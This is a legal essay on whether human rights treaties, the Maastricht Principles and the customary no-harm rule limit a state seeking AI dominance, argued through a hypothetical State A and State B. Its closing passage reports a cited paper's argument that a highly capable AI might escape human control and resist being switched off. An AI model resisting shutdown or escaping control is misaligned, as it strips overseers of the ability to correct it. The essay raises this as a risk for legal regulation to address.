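# Human rights duties to people abroad as a limit on national AI dominance

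## The question, and the treaties it turns on

International human rights law limits what governments may do to people. It developed mainly to restrain how a state treats people inside its own borders, but competition between countries in artificial intelligence (AI) could also affect people abroad. Several governments want to lead in AI, and some want to keep that lead permanently. AI dominance is a lead large and lasting enough for one state to set terms for others. People in other countries would live with the results of such dominance and could not vote out the government that held it. Lawyers disagree about whether that government would owe them anything under human rights law, and much of the disagreement is about a few words in two treaties from 1966.

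### State A and State B

Suppose State A hosts the leading AI companies and its government wants their lead to be permanent. State B has no comparable industry. Its hospitals, banks and ministries run on models and cloud services rented from abroad, mostly from State A.

State A's government speeds up AI development and asks for only weak safeguards on what companies train and release. It denies State B the most advanced chips and models. It uses AI to watch people in State B and to influence what they read and believe. Finally, it uses its lead to bargain. For example, State B may keep its access if it drops a tax on State A's companies or changes its vote at the United Nations.

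State A need not match any real government in every respect to be a useful case, but the ambition behind it is real. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) lists a January 2025 order to "enhance America's global AI dominance". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), a June 2026 fact sheet about AI in the national security agencies, also uses "dominance" in a section heading. Another fact sheet from that month, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes an effort to make the United States "the global leader in AI". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) records that an order of September 29, 2026 replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".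 The aim stayed the same. Days later, the president announced a body to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" in the field, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). A heading in a fact sheet is a slogan, though, and "dominance" there may mean little more than first place.

China's official language is different because it combines a plan to lead in AI with a public objection to anyone else's dominance. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of making the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organization for cooperation on AI and warned against letting the technology become exclusive to a few countries and companies.

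State A's four acts have real counterparts, some stronger than others. On speed, the White House lists a December 2025 order to shield AI companies from a "costly compliance regime" of differing state laws. The order removes some rules, but this doesn't prove that the remaining safeguards are weak. On denial, the US Commerce Department began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has revised the rules several times since. But a July 2025 order that the White House cites promotes the export of "full-stack" American AI, a package that includes chips, models and the layers between them. A country that buys the whole package may end up more dependent than one that gets nothing.

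The evidence for watching and influencing people abroad is more indirect. The March 2026 US cyber strategy covers "both offensive and defensive missions", and offensive operations reach into foreign networks, but that is not the same as monitoring a foreign public. *Human Rights at Risk in the Sprint Toward AI Sovereignty*, a Just Security article by researchers who worked on Freedom House's annual internet report, describes rules that require chatbots in China to follow the Communist Party line on sensitive topics. It also reports a November 2025 experiment by Gazzetta, a media research lab, which found that the chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek had more information about labor organizing in China than ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, but suppressed more of it. Someone in State B who relies on such a chatbot may receive the same censored answers. Governments seldom announce in advance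 that they will extract concessions, and that part of the case remains the most hypothetical.

Real examples of State B are easier to find. Leaders who call for "AI sovereignty", meaning domestic control over AI systems, data and computing power, often cite American or Chinese dominance as the reason, Just Security reports. Brazil announced a $4 billion AI plan in July 2024, and South Korea is backing five groups of companies to build a Korean model. Many such projects still run on American or Chinese equipment. The United States and China also depend on others. Companies in Taiwan make 90 percent of advanced chips, and the Dutch firm ASML holds 90 percent of the market for the lithography machines that chipmakers need. So full dominance is still only an aim. The main danger described in the Just Security article is that governments in State B's position will use home-grown AI to censor and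 watch their own people. State B's government owes its people at least whatever State A owes them.

### Treaty, custom and soft law

A human rights treaty is a written agreement in which states promise one another to treat people in certain ways. Unlike a trade agreement, it is made for the benefit of individuals who are not parties to it. A treaty binds a state that ratifies it or accedes to it (accession has the same effect as ratification, for a state that did not sign first). A state that has only signed must not defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify, but the treaty's duties do not yet apply to it.

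Customary international law can bind states that never signed a treaty. A customary rule exists when states generally follow a practice and do so because they believe the law requires it, and anyone relying on the rule has to show both. Under the no-harm rule, for example, a state must not let activities under its jurisdiction or control cause significant harm to other states. States have had little time to build up a practice specific to advanced AI, so people who argue from custom mostly stretch older rules like this one to cover it.

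Soft law consists of declarations, principles and resolutions that are not binding in themselves but may state binding law or help to shape it. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948, began as soft law. According to the UN fact sheet *The Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights*, the Declaration and two 1966 treaties form the "International Bill of Human Rights" and have inspired more than 50 later instruments.

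Most of the argument about State A relies on those two treaties. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) protects, among other things, life, privacy, free expression and the right to vote. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (ICESCR) covers work, health, education and a share in the benefits of scientific progress. Nearly all states have joined each treaty. In 2026, the United Nations counted 175 parties to the ICCPR and 173 to the ICESCR.

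Each Covenant has a treaty body, a committee of experts that monitors compliance. *UN Treaty Bodies and China*, by the advocacy group Human Rights in China, explains that states nominate and elect the members, who serve in a personal capacity. The committees periodically review each state's record and publish "general comments" on what the treaty means. Their interpretations carry weight but are not binding. A committee can hear complaints from individuals only against a state that has agreed to the procedure.

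### What the duties are, and to whom states owe them

Human rights lawyers divide a state's duties into three kinds. Respecting a right means not interfering with it. Protecting it means stopping others, such as companies, from interfering. Fulfilling it means taking steps so that people enjoy it in practice.

State A's conduct raises all three duties. When its agencies use AI to read the messages of people in State B, the complaint is that State A has failed to respect their privacy. Weak safeguards raise the duty to protect, because a private company's model would be the direct cause of harm. Denying chips and models to State B's hospitals raises the duty to fulfil, which is the hardest of the three to invoke across a border because it requires State A to help as well as show restraint. Coercive demands on State B's government are hard to classify, because they affect individuals only through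 how that government responds. State A would also plead national security for much of this, and rights law contains security exceptions, which exclude or excuse conduct that a state says its security requires.

All of this assumes that State A has duties toward people in State B. A human rights duty toward people outside a state's territory is called an extraterritorial obligation, and the search for one begins with the Covenants' scope clauses.

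Article 2(1) of the ICCPR commits each party "to respect and to ensure" the Covenant's rights to "all individuals within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". This wording does not depend on nationality, so the Covenant protects a citizen of State B who lives in State A. It is harder to say whether State A has duties to a citizen of State B who stays at home. Jurisdiction here means the link between a state and a person that must exist before the treaty imposes duties toward that person. Outside a state's own territory, the most widely accepted ground for jurisdiction is effective control, meaning physical power over territory or a person, as when an army occupies a town or agents hold a prisoner. State A has no such power over someone in State B whose messages its software scans. The word "and" in Article 2(1) is also in dispute, since it could mean that a person must meet both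 conditions or that the Covenant covers people who meet either one.

Article 2(1) of the United Nations' *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966) is worded differently. Each party undertakes "to take steps, individually and through international assistance and co-operation", and "to the maximum of its available resources", with the goal of "achieving progressively the full realization" of the rights. The clause refers explicitly to international action and does not mention territory or jurisdiction.

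The ICESCR does not state a territorial limit, which could mean that the drafters wanted none or that they took one for granted. The treaty's reference to cooperation favors the first reading, but it does not settle how much cooperation each state owes, or to whom. The ICESCR may apply more widely than the ICCPR, but it leaves governments far more room because it requires them to take steps toward a goal rather than to respect and ensure rights now.

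Article 1, which is the same in both Covenants, recognizes the right of self-determination, a people's right to freely decide its political status and pursue its own development. The article comes before the scope clauses, in a separate part of each treaty. It requires parties to promote and respect this right, which belongs to peoples rather than individuals.

### Who has accepted what

The dates below for the ICCPR come from a UN status list, *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights*, and from the UN's *Optional Protocol to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights*, the separate treaty by which states accept individual complaints. The dates for the other Covenant come from two entries in the Dutch government's treaty database, *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* and *Optional Protocol to the International Covenant on Economic, Social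 and Cultural Rights*.

| State | ICCPR | ICCPR individual complaints | ICESCR | ICESCR individual complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Ratified 1992 | Not accepted | Signed 1977, not ratified | Not accepted |
| China | Signed 1998, not ratified | Not accepted | Ratified 2001 | Not accepted |
| United Kingdom | Ratified 1976 | Not accepted | Ratified 1976 | Not accepted |
| France | Acceded 1980 | Accepted 1984 | Acceded 1980 | Accepted 2015 |

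The United States and China best fit the role of State A, and each has ratified only one of the two Covenants. The United States ratified the one with a jurisdiction clause, and China ratified the one without. A treaty claim against the United States therefore has to overcome the limit in the words "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction", while a claim against China avoids that limit but has to rest on the weaker duty to take steps. Hong Kong and Macao are exceptions, because both Covenants apply there (UN Human Rights Council, 2018).

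Neither government lets individuals complain to the committees under either Covenant. When the United States ratified the ICCPR, it agreed to let other states bring complaints against it under Article 41, according to the *United States of America Ratification History*, so State B's government might be able to complain even though its citizens cannot. The European Court of Human Rights, which applies a separate treaty, can also hear cases about British and French conduct.

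States can attach conditions when they agree to let a committee hear complaints. France declared that the ICCPR's committee may hear people "subject to the jurisdiction of the French Republic" and did not mention territory. Türkiye limited complaints to events within its national boundaries. Governments can evidently write a territorial limit when they want one, but France conceded little by this wording, because the meaning of "jurisdiction" is in dispute.

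### Four views of State A's duties

The broadest view is that State A owes human rights duties to everyone its conduct foreseeably affects, wherever they live. Supporters cite the Maastricht Principles, a 2011 expert statement on economic, social and cultural rights. A more moderate view is that State A may keep its lead but owes due diligence, meaning that it must do what can reasonably be expected of it to prevent harm abroad. Others argue that dominance wrongs State B's people as a whole by taking away their power to decide their own political and economic future. The narrowest view is that a state owes human rights duties abroad only where it has effective control, which would leave most of what State A does to politics and other branches of law.

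## The view that states owe rights duties to everyone they foreseeably affect

State A's choices about which AI systems to build, sell or withhold can determine whether a clinic in State B keeps its diagnostic software, or whether a clerk there keeps her job. On the broadest view, State A owes the clerk human rights duties if it could foresee the effect on her. People have human rights because they are human, and supporters of this view see no reason why a government should answer for harm at home but not abroad. The Maastricht Principles are their most detailed legal text.

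### Who wrote the Maastricht Principles

Experts adopted the Principles on September 28, 2011, at a meeting convened by Maastricht University and the International Commission of Jurists, a non-governmental organization of judges and lawyers. The final text, the International Commission of Jurists' *Maastricht Principles on Extraterritorial Obligations of States* (2012), has 44 principles and 40 signatories. At the time, two signatories sat on the committee that monitors the ICESCR and two on the ICCPR's committee. Others were UN special rapporteurs (independent experts who report on a particular subject), professors, or staff of groups such as Amnesty International. All signed as individuals, so the text commits no government or employer.

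The signatories relied on more than a decade of legal research and presented the result as a clarification of existing law. Their sources include the ICESCR, the Universal Declaration and the UN Charter. The Charter is the most useful of these in a case against the United States, which belongs to the UN but has not ratified the ICESCR. In Article 56, UN members pledge "joint and separate action" toward aims that include universal respect for human rights. The pledge has no territorial limit, but it is very general and sets no specific rule about AI.

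A year later, six members of the drafting group published *Commentary to the Maastricht Principles on Extraterritorial Obligations of States* (De Schutter, Eide and colleagues, 2012). They deny that every state must secure the rights of every person in the world, and say a state has duties abroad only in the circumstances the Principles describe. The Principles also cover only economic, social and cultural rights, although the six think broadly similar duties exist for civil and political rights. In State A's case, the Principles therefore cover jobs and health care in State B but not private messages.

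### When a duty arises

Principle 8 distinguishes duties about a state's own conduct from duties to help. The duties about conduct cover anything a state does or fails to do, at home or abroad, that affects people's rights elsewhere. The duties to help, called "obligations of a global character", require states to act alone and together to realize rights everywhere. Suppose a company in State A sells State B's hospitals a triage system that wrongly turns patients away. State A could have regulated the company, so its failure to do so is part of the cause. If State B's hospitals have no triage system, State A has done nothing to them, and only a duty to help could apply.

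Principle 9 gives a state jurisdiction if it has effective control over a situation, if its conduct has foreseeable effects on people's rights, or if it is "in a position to exercise decisive influence" or to take measures to realize rights abroad. State A has no effective control in State B.

The broad view extends states' duties mainly by counting foreseeable effects. De Schutter and colleagues explain that this ground applies only if a state's authorities knew, or should have known, that their conduct would substantially affect rights in another territory, which excludes remote consequences. They cite human rights courts and committees in support, although those bodies have mostly dealt with narrower situations.

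Principle 13 bars states from foreseeably creating a "real risk" of impairing economic, social and cultural rights abroad, and uncertainty about the impact is no justification. Because many forecasts about AI are uncertain, these two requirements can seem to conflict. De Schutter and colleagues reconcile them by requiring more than a hypothetical risk but less than scientific proof. A government also cannot avoid responsibility by failing to investigate. Whether a risk is "real" depends on how likely the harm is, not how severe it would be. If State A's companies already sell software that replaces office workers, job losses in State B are a real risk. A prediction that some future model will ruin State B's whole economy would not meet the standard without evidence that this is likely. Once a risk is real, State A must do more to prevent it if the potential harm is more severe.

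State B's mistakes would not excuse State A. If State B's regulators approved the faulty triage system without testing it, State A could still be responsible for its part in the harm, provided the harm was foreseeable.

### An impact assessment for a national AI strategy

Principle 14 requires a state to assess, in advance and with public participation, how its laws and policies could affect these rights abroad. The state must publish the results and use them to prevent violations. Environmental law has a similar duty. The International Court of Justice found in 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills on a shared river, that general international law may now require an environmental assessment where an industrial project risks significant harm across a border. An AI strategy is much harder to assess than a pulp mill, because it has no single site and the people it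 affects could live anywhere.

Principle 14 does not specify a method, and De Schutter and colleagues suggest borrowing from existing assessments of companies and trade agreements. State A would have to assess each measure in its strategy, roughly as follows.

| Measure in State A's strategy | What the assessment would need to establish | What State A might change |
|---|---|---|
| Faster development with weak safeguards | Which systems will reach clinics, schools and employers abroad, how often they fail, and whose work they replace | Test systems before export, or delay their release |
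| Limits on exports of chips and models | Which essential services abroad rely on them, and whether substitutes exist | Exempt hospitals and schools |
| Deals to export complete AI systems | Whether the buyer could switch suppliers, and what would happen to public services if access stopped | Guarantee notice and continued service |
| Use of access as a bargaining tool | What the concession would cost State B's health or education budget | Drop the demand |

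People in State B would need a chance to take part, directly or through representatives. Although they cannot vote in State A, this would give them a hearing in its planning, but not a veto. They would need to be heard more than once, because the duty to look for risks continues and companies update AI models after release.

Publication would be the most awkward requirement for a government that wants dominance, because an accurate account of which countries could not manage without State A's models would also show which countries it could pressure. Principle 14 contains no exception for secrets, and State A would certainly argue for one.

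### Interference, embargoes, companies and help

Principle 20 prohibits direct interference, in which a state impairs rights abroad without any other state's involvement. State A would breach it by remotely switching off software that State B's clinics need to treat patients. Principle 21 covers interference that works through another government. State A may not impair State B's ability to meet its own duties, or knowingly help or coerce State B to breach them. State A would be helping with a breach if it supplied software knowing that State B's government would use it to cut an ethnic minority off from welfare payments.

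Coercion is hard to prove. De Schutter and colleagues follow the International Law Commission, a UN body that codifies international law, in requiring pressure that leaves the other state "no effective choice but to comply". Making refusal expensive is not enough. State B has a choice as long as it can rent models from someone else, so coercion would become easier to prove as State A's lead grew and left fewer alternatives.

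But Principle 21 does not always require coercion. If State A demands that State B drop a tax on its companies, and the tax pays for clinics, the demand could impair State B's ability to provide health care even if State B was free to refuse. A demand for a vote at the United Nations would be harder to challenge, because it rarely deprives anyone of health care or schooling.

Principle 22 requires states to avoid embargoes that impair these rights. It forbids embargoes "in all circumstances" on goods and services that a government needs in order to provide the minimum level of each right. Food and medicine clearly qualify, and software that a hospital cannot run without might, but an advanced chip does not obviously qualify. The principle does not protect incomes as such, so a manufacturer in State B that merely earned less because of chip controls could not rely on it.

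Under Principles 24 and 25, a state must regulate companies that are registered there, or have their center of activity or substantial business there, so that they do not impair rights abroad. State A hosts the leading AI companies, so this duty covers most of the industry. Under Principle 26, a state that cannot regulate a company should use whatever influence it has, for example through public contracts or diplomacy. In each case State A is responsible for its own failure to act. De Schutter and colleagues add that strong state support for a company does not make the company's conduct the state's own. The state would have to control the particular conduct. State A could therefore subsidize a national champion without becoming responsible for everything the champion does, but it would still have to regulate the champion.

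Principles 29 to 31 set out the duties to help. States must work toward international rules on matters such as trade and investment that make it easier to realize rights everywhere, and they should agree on who does what. Each must also contribute in proportion to its economic, technical and technological capacities and its influence in international decisions. According to De Schutter and colleagues, technological capacity may include control over technologies and ownership of intellectual property. On that basis, State A would owe more than an equally rich country with no AI industry. It might offer State B's clinics cheap access to models, train engineers there, or support rules that keep essential services running during a trade dispute. The ICESCR's right to share in the benefits of science also supports such duties.

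### Whether a bigger lead brings bigger duties

The phrase "decisive influence" in Principle 9(c) fits AI dominance well, because a state that can set terms for others has decisive influence over them almost by definition. Each step State A took toward dominance would then bring more people within its jurisdiction, and it would owe all of them the full set of duties to respect, protect and fulfil their rights.

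De Schutter and colleagues support a weaker claim. They give this ground one paragraph and never define "decisive influence". They tie it mainly to international assistance and cooperation, and refer readers to the principles on fulfilling rights for the details. Under those principles, duties grow with capacity, so a bigger lead would require State A to do more to help, but it would not make State A responsible for whatever goes wrong in a country that depends on it.

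Another part of the Commentary counts against the stronger claim. It quotes the International Law Commission's observation that tribunals do not hold a dominant state responsible for a dependent state's wrongs merely because it could have interfered; the dominant state must actually have used its power. This does not affect State A's own duty to help, but it makes dependence alone a poor basis for blame.

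The wording of Principle 9 is still broader than the Commentary's explanation, because it attaches all three kinds of duty to every ground. State B's lawyers would therefore quote the Principle, while State A's would quote the Commentary. The Commentary's reading is more plausible because, on the wider reading, a dominant state would owe full duties to people whether or not its conduct affected them, so the ground of foreseeable effects would add little in a case like this one.

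Principle 9(c) also applies only to action "in accordance with international law", and Principle 10 adds that duties abroad do not authorize a state to violate the UN Charter. State A could not use its responsibility for State B's patients to justify taking over State B's hospitals or overriding its AI laws. Without these limits, states could invoke the theory to defend the kind of dominance it is meant to restrain.

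### How official bodies have used the same reasoning

The Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (CESCR), the ICESCR's treaty body, adopted much of this reasoning in a general comment on business, *General comment No. 24 (2017) on State obligations* (2017). The treaty does not mention territory, and the committee takes this to mean that states' duties under it extend abroad. The committee argues that a treaty calling for international cooperation would contradict itself if it let a state stay passive while a company based there harmed people in another country.

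A state breaches the Covenant if it fails to take reasonable measures that could have prevented a company's violation, even if other causes contributed. The state need not have foreseen the violation, as long as it was reasonably foreseeable. The committee also wants states to assess the human rights impact of trade and investment treaties before they conclude them, which is a narrower version of Principle 14.

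Some of its examples would apply easily to AI. The committee says states can fail to protect people by lowering the criteria for approving new medicines, and weakening safeguards for medical AI looks much the same. The committee also objects to governments that cut corporate taxes solely to attract investors, because the resulting "race to the bottom" leaves every state with less money for health and education. Governments that weaken AI rules to keep companies at home may start a similar race, although the committee did not make that comparison.

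General Comment 24 is narrower than the Maastricht Principles because it does not adopt foreseeable effects as a separate ground of jurisdiction. It applies the Covenant abroad "in situations over which States parties may exercise control", with that control based mostly on a state's power over its own companies. The difference may matter little for weak safeguards, where State A plainly controls the companies, but it matters more when State A's policies affect State B through prices or lost jobs. Like other general comments, General Comment 24 is not binding.

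The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights has not yet devoted a general comment to AI. Its 2025 comment on the environment outlines extraterritorial obligations, as the Human Rights Defenders blog's *CESCR General Comment* (2025) notes, but leaves out AI. Surasky (2025), in *The Unforgivable Silence of the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights*, calls the gap unacceptable. In February 2026 the committee held "an initial reflection" on AI while still drafting a comment on armed conflict, according to UN Geneva (2026).

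Other UN bodies have moved faster. In June 2026 the UN human rights office published a report on what states must do about AI. According to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, the report covers AI that states design, develop, procure, sell, deploy or operate, so it applies to states that build and export AI as well as those that buy it. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's summary of the report, *artificial intelligence (AI)*, lists recommendations that closely resemble Principles 13 and 14: continuous impact assessments, consultation, and precaution where states cannot reduce a risk enough. But the summary mentions cross-border risks as a reason for states to cooperate, which is weaker than a duty that State A owes to a clerk in State B. An earlier report by the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights (2025) is less useful here because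 it deals with states and businesses that, like State B, buy and use AI without developing it.

### Experts, limits and shared duties

The Maastricht Principles are not themselves law, because they come from forty experts and no state signed them. Supporters reply that the Principles restate law that already binds states, and that governments have since endorsed parts of them. The UN Human Rights Council, whose members are states, endorsed guiding principles on extreme poverty in its resolution 21/11. CESCR points out that, under those guidelines, states should avoid conduct that creates a foreseeable risk to the rights of people living in poverty abroad, and should assess the impact of their policies there. These provisions are very close to Maastricht Principles 13 and 14. UN experts have also relied on the Maastricht Principles. In 2015 the special rapporteur on Indigenous peoples recommended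 them to governments that were negotiating rules for transnational companies, according to Maastricht University's *Human Rights Beyond Borders* (2016).

This reply only partly succeeds, because a government can endorse guidance without accepting a binding rule. The support from the ICESCR's committee is also less independent than it looks, since two of its members signed the Principles in 2011 and General Comment 24 cites the Commentary. In a footnote, the committee describes the Principles as a restatement of current law that also contributes to its "progressive development", but it does not say which principles restate the law and which change it.

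De Schutter and colleagues admit that states still disagree about whether the ICESCR's duty to cooperate is legally binding. The treaty's drafters disagreed about whether anyone could claim assistance as a right, and they never voted on the question. When states later negotiated the complaints procedure, some industrialized countries accepted a moral responsibility but not a legal one. Even sympathetic scholars regard the project as unfinished. In *The Routledge Handbook on Extraterritorial Human Rights Obligations*, a reassessment ten years on, Gibney, Erdem Türkelli and colleagues ask how these duties "might come to be more fully recognized", though two of the four editors signed the Principles themselves. Existing law gives reasonable support to the duties to avoid harm and to regulate companies, but much less to a duty to share AI with other countries.

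Critics also doubt that Principle 9(c) has any limit. Besides states with decisive influence, it covers any state in a position "to take measures" to realize rights abroad. A rich country can nearly always do something for nearly anyone, so jurisdiction would no longer rule out any claims. Foreseeability may not rule out many claims about AI either, because governments and companies publish forecasts of its global effects, and it is hard to call an effect unforeseeable after predicting it.

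Under the Principles, effects must be substantial and not too remote. De Schutter and colleagues expect a state to make "adequate and reasonable" use of its resources, and Principle 32 puts disadvantaged groups and minimum levels of each right first. These rules limit how much State A owes, but not how many people it owes something to. The large number of people is a serious problem for duties to help, though not much of one for duties not to harm, because State A can refrain from harming a billion people as easily as one. If State A owes everyone a reasonable effort to help, it can point to almost any aid program as its effort, and the duty would do little to restrain a government racing for dominance.

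A related difficulty is that several states may owe the same help. Companies in the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands each control an essential step in making advanced chips. If State B's hospitals lack computing power, each government can say that the others should provide it. De Schutter and colleagues acknowledge that international law does not yet divide such duties precisely. Under Principle 30, states should agree on a division, and the lack of one does not excuse any of them. But without an agreed division, it is hard for a state or anyone else to tell whether it has met its share.

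Aid and climate policy offer precedents for fixing each state's share. In 1970 the UN General Assembly set a target for rich countries to give 0.7 percent of national product in aid, and the ICESCR's committee treats that figure as part of the duty to assist. Climate treaties divide the work by responsibility and capacity. No comparable formula exists for AI, and one based on computing power would need agreement from the countries that have the most of it. The committee's planned comment on armed conflict will address responsibilities under "shared or joint authority", according to NORRAG's *Call for inputs* (2026), but an occupation by several armies differs greatly from a chip supply chain.

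The lack of a formula matters less for the duty not to harm. Each state is responsible for its own conduct, so State A cannot defend weak safeguards by pointing out that a rival's are weaker. Dominance would also make the duties to help easier to assign. While several countries have advanced AI, each can wait for another to help State B. If State A kept the technology to itself, only State A could provide that help.

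## The view that a state may lead but must take care to prevent harm abroad

The duty not to harm people abroad is the best supported part of the broad view, and it does not depend on the Maastricht Principles. States have argued about damage across borders for about a century, and a more moderate position borrows the rules that resulted. It allows State A to seek a lead in AI, and even to keep one permanently, as long as it takes reasonable care to prevent serious harm in other countries.

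The position rests mainly on the no-harm rule. This rule is customary law, so it binds both the United States and China, whichever Covenant each has ratified. The drawback is that State A owes the duty to State B as a country, so the clerk in State B benefits from the rule but cannot invoke it herself.

### From a smelter to pulp mills

The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, traces the rule to a dispute over fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, which damaged farms and forests in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal decided that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state. The harm had to be serious and the evidence "clear and convincing". Canada had to pay compensation, but the smelter stayed open under limits on its emissions.

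The court itself first stated the principle in 1949, in a case about mines in Albanian waters that had damaged two British warships in the Corfu Channel and killed more than forty sailors. Britain could not show who had laid the mines, but the court held Albania responsible because it must have known about them and gave no warning. The court said that every state has an obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts contrary to other states' rights. The judges accepted circumstantial evidence of what Albania knew, since Britain could not investigate on Albanian territory. State B would have the same difficulty if it had to prove what State A's government knew about a secret AI program.

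The duty had become more demanding by 2010, when the court decided the pulp mills dispute between Argentina and Uruguay. The court said a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to keep activities under its jurisdiction from significantly damaging another state's environment. It found that Uruguay had broken a treaty duty to notify Argentina before authorizing the mills. Argentina failed to prove unlawful pollution, however, and the one mill in operation kept running. A government can therefore break its duties of notice and consultation without causing any damage.

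### What the climate opinion decided

On July 23, 2025, the International Court of Justice issued an advisory opinion on climate change at the request of the UN General Assembly. Such an opinion does not bind states (law firm Simmons & Simmons, *The ICJ's Climate Change Advisory Opinion*, 2025), but it is authoritative guidance on existing law. The judges were unanimous, which had happened in only four earlier advisory opinions in almost 80 years, according to the American Society of International Law.

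The International Court of Justice concluded that the no-harm rule applies to the climate, even though the harm comes from many countries' combined emissions and it may be hard to identify any one state's share. The court rejected some governments' argument that the rule covers only direct damage, such as fumes from one plant. Harm from AI could also come from several countries at once, for example if companies in each released a somewhat unsafe model and criminals used them all.

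The court called the standard of care for the climate "stringent" and asked for heightened vigilance because the risk is "indisputably established" and threatens every state, and because a UN scientific panel regularly reports on the evidence. These reasons are specific to the climate, so a court would have to decide separately whether the same standard should apply to AI.

The court found that climate change may impair human rights, including the rights to life, health, privacy and an adequate standard of living. States must therefore take measures to protect the climate, including by regulating private companies. The court added that human rights law and the customary duties "inform each other", so a government must consider each when carrying out the other. For the moderate view, this is the main link between the no-harm rule and human rights. If State A exports a model that endangers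 patients, their right to health helps to show why the harm is serious and what State A should do about it.

But the court did not say whether State A owes those patients anything under the human rights treaties. It recalled its earlier findings that the ICCPR applies when a state exercises jurisdiction abroad and that the ICESCR may too. Then it declined to determine when a state exercises such jurisdiction, and most claims by people in State B depend on that question. It also noted that treaty duties and customary duties differ in scope. State B's government could therefore rely on the no-harm rule even if its citizens had no treaty claim.

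### How much care is enough

Coco and Dias (2024), in *‘Handle with Care’*, describe due diligence as a flexible standard of conduct, not a separate rule. The standard appears in a "patchwork" of international duties, including the no-harm rule, the Corfu Channel principle and human rights law. They argue that states must meet it when they design, develop and deploy AI. Their chapter appears in a handbook on warfare, but these duties also apply in peacetime.

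A judge would begin with what State A knew or should have known. The International Court of Justice expects governments to look for scientific information, so a state that could have investigated cannot use ignorance as a defence. State A hosts the leading companies and can ask them for test results. It has also heard their executives' public warnings. Koh and Walton (2026) treat those warnings as a reason for urgent international legal efforts in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*.

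It is harder to settle what State A should have foreseen. As Coco and Dias explain, AI systems learn from past data and can fail in situations that the data did not cover, and even experts often cannot explain a particular decision. State A may not be able to know which patient a faulty triage system will turn away, but it can foresee that an untested system will turn some patients away wrongly, and that is enough to require testing.

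The judge would then consider how serious the harm could be and how likely it is. The International Court of Justice assesses the two together and requires more care as either increases. It also considers long-term risks from current activities. State A could not wait until a model had hurt someone, because the duty applies as soon as there is a risk of significant harm.

The standard also rises with a state's capacity, so a rich state with experienced regulators must do more than a poor one. A state that lacks the means to obtain or act on scientific information may be excused for failing to prevent harm, though no state is exempt altogether. As State A's laboratories get better at testing models, for example, State A must do more testing. On the moderate view, a bigger lead therefore brings bigger duties, whether or not everyone who depends on State A falls within its jurisdiction.

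The remaining issue is what State A did. It needs laws that cover private companies as well as public agencies, and it has to monitor and enforce them. Where a suitable safety technology is readily available, the court expects states to use it. Non-binding international standards can also help define proper care, so a voluntary code on model testing might count against a government that ignored it. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) finds essential gaps in legal liability, especially that of model developers, for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). If State A left such gaps open, State B could cite them as evidence of poor regulation.

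Impact assessment is part of the same duty. Governments may assess widespread risks through general procedures, but the court calls for separate assessments of particularly significant projects that contribute to emissions. By analogy, State A might assess ordinary AI products as a group and its largest training projects one by one. But under customary law each state chooses the content of its assessments, so State A has much more freedom than it would under the Maastricht Principles.

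State A must also notify and consult other states when an activity creates a risk of significant harm and consultation is necessary to work out how to prevent it. It has a duty to cooperate as well, which the court says requires good-faith efforts toward collective action but does not require states to conclude treaties. Both findings concern the environment, so State B would still have to show that they extend to AI.

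Coco and Dias propose a similar list for AI: impact assessments, testing and training, continued oversight, human involvement and regulation. Several of these steps come before anyone uses the system. For military AI, *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* likewise finds that a state can be responsible for failures during development, before deployment.

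### Unlikely disasters

Some of the worst forecasts about AI concern events that may well never happen. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing harm across borders cover such risks, because they define risk to include a low probability of disastrous harm as well as a high probability of significant harm. Under the articles, a state cannot dismiss a possible catastrophe merely because it is unlikely. The Maastricht Principles are narrower, since likelihood alone decides whether a risk is "real" under Principle 13.

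As an example with invented numbers, suppose State A's regulators are examining two systems. A biology model has a 1 percent chance of helping someone start an epidemic that harms 10 million people in State B. A medical chatbot has a 50 percent chance of harming 1,000 people there through bad advice. Multiplying each chance by the number of people gives an average of 100,000 people harmed by the biology model and 500 by the chatbot.

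By that measure the biology model is 200 times as dangerous, although there is a 99 percent chance that it harms nobody. The two averages would be equal only if the probability of the epidemic fell to 1 in 20,000. A safety test that halved the epidemic risk would reduce the average by 50,000 people, a hundred times the chatbot's total. Both systems fall within the Commission's definition, so State A would have to take care with both, but it should clearly take more care with the biology model.

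No court has adopted this arithmetic as a legal test, and it works only if someone can estimate the probabilities. If qualified experts put the chance of an epidemic anywhere from 0.001 percent to 5 percent, the average ranges from 100 people to 500,000. At the low end, the chatbot is the bigger problem. Experts normally disagree this widely about the most extreme predictions for AI, and the case for regulation then depends on how the law treats uncertainty.

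### An argument from precaution and the right to life

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. They say laws such as the European Union's AI Act address only narrower dangers.

They begin with the danger that an AI system more capable than people might escape human control and pursue its goals in ways that harm people, even if nobody gave it a harmful goal. It could resist being switched off, because it cannot achieve a goal while it is off. They accept that scientists disagree about whether the threat exists, and claim only that the risk is not zero. In a 2022 survey they cite, more than a third of researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.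 Unlike with climate change, there may be no chance to learn from a mistake.

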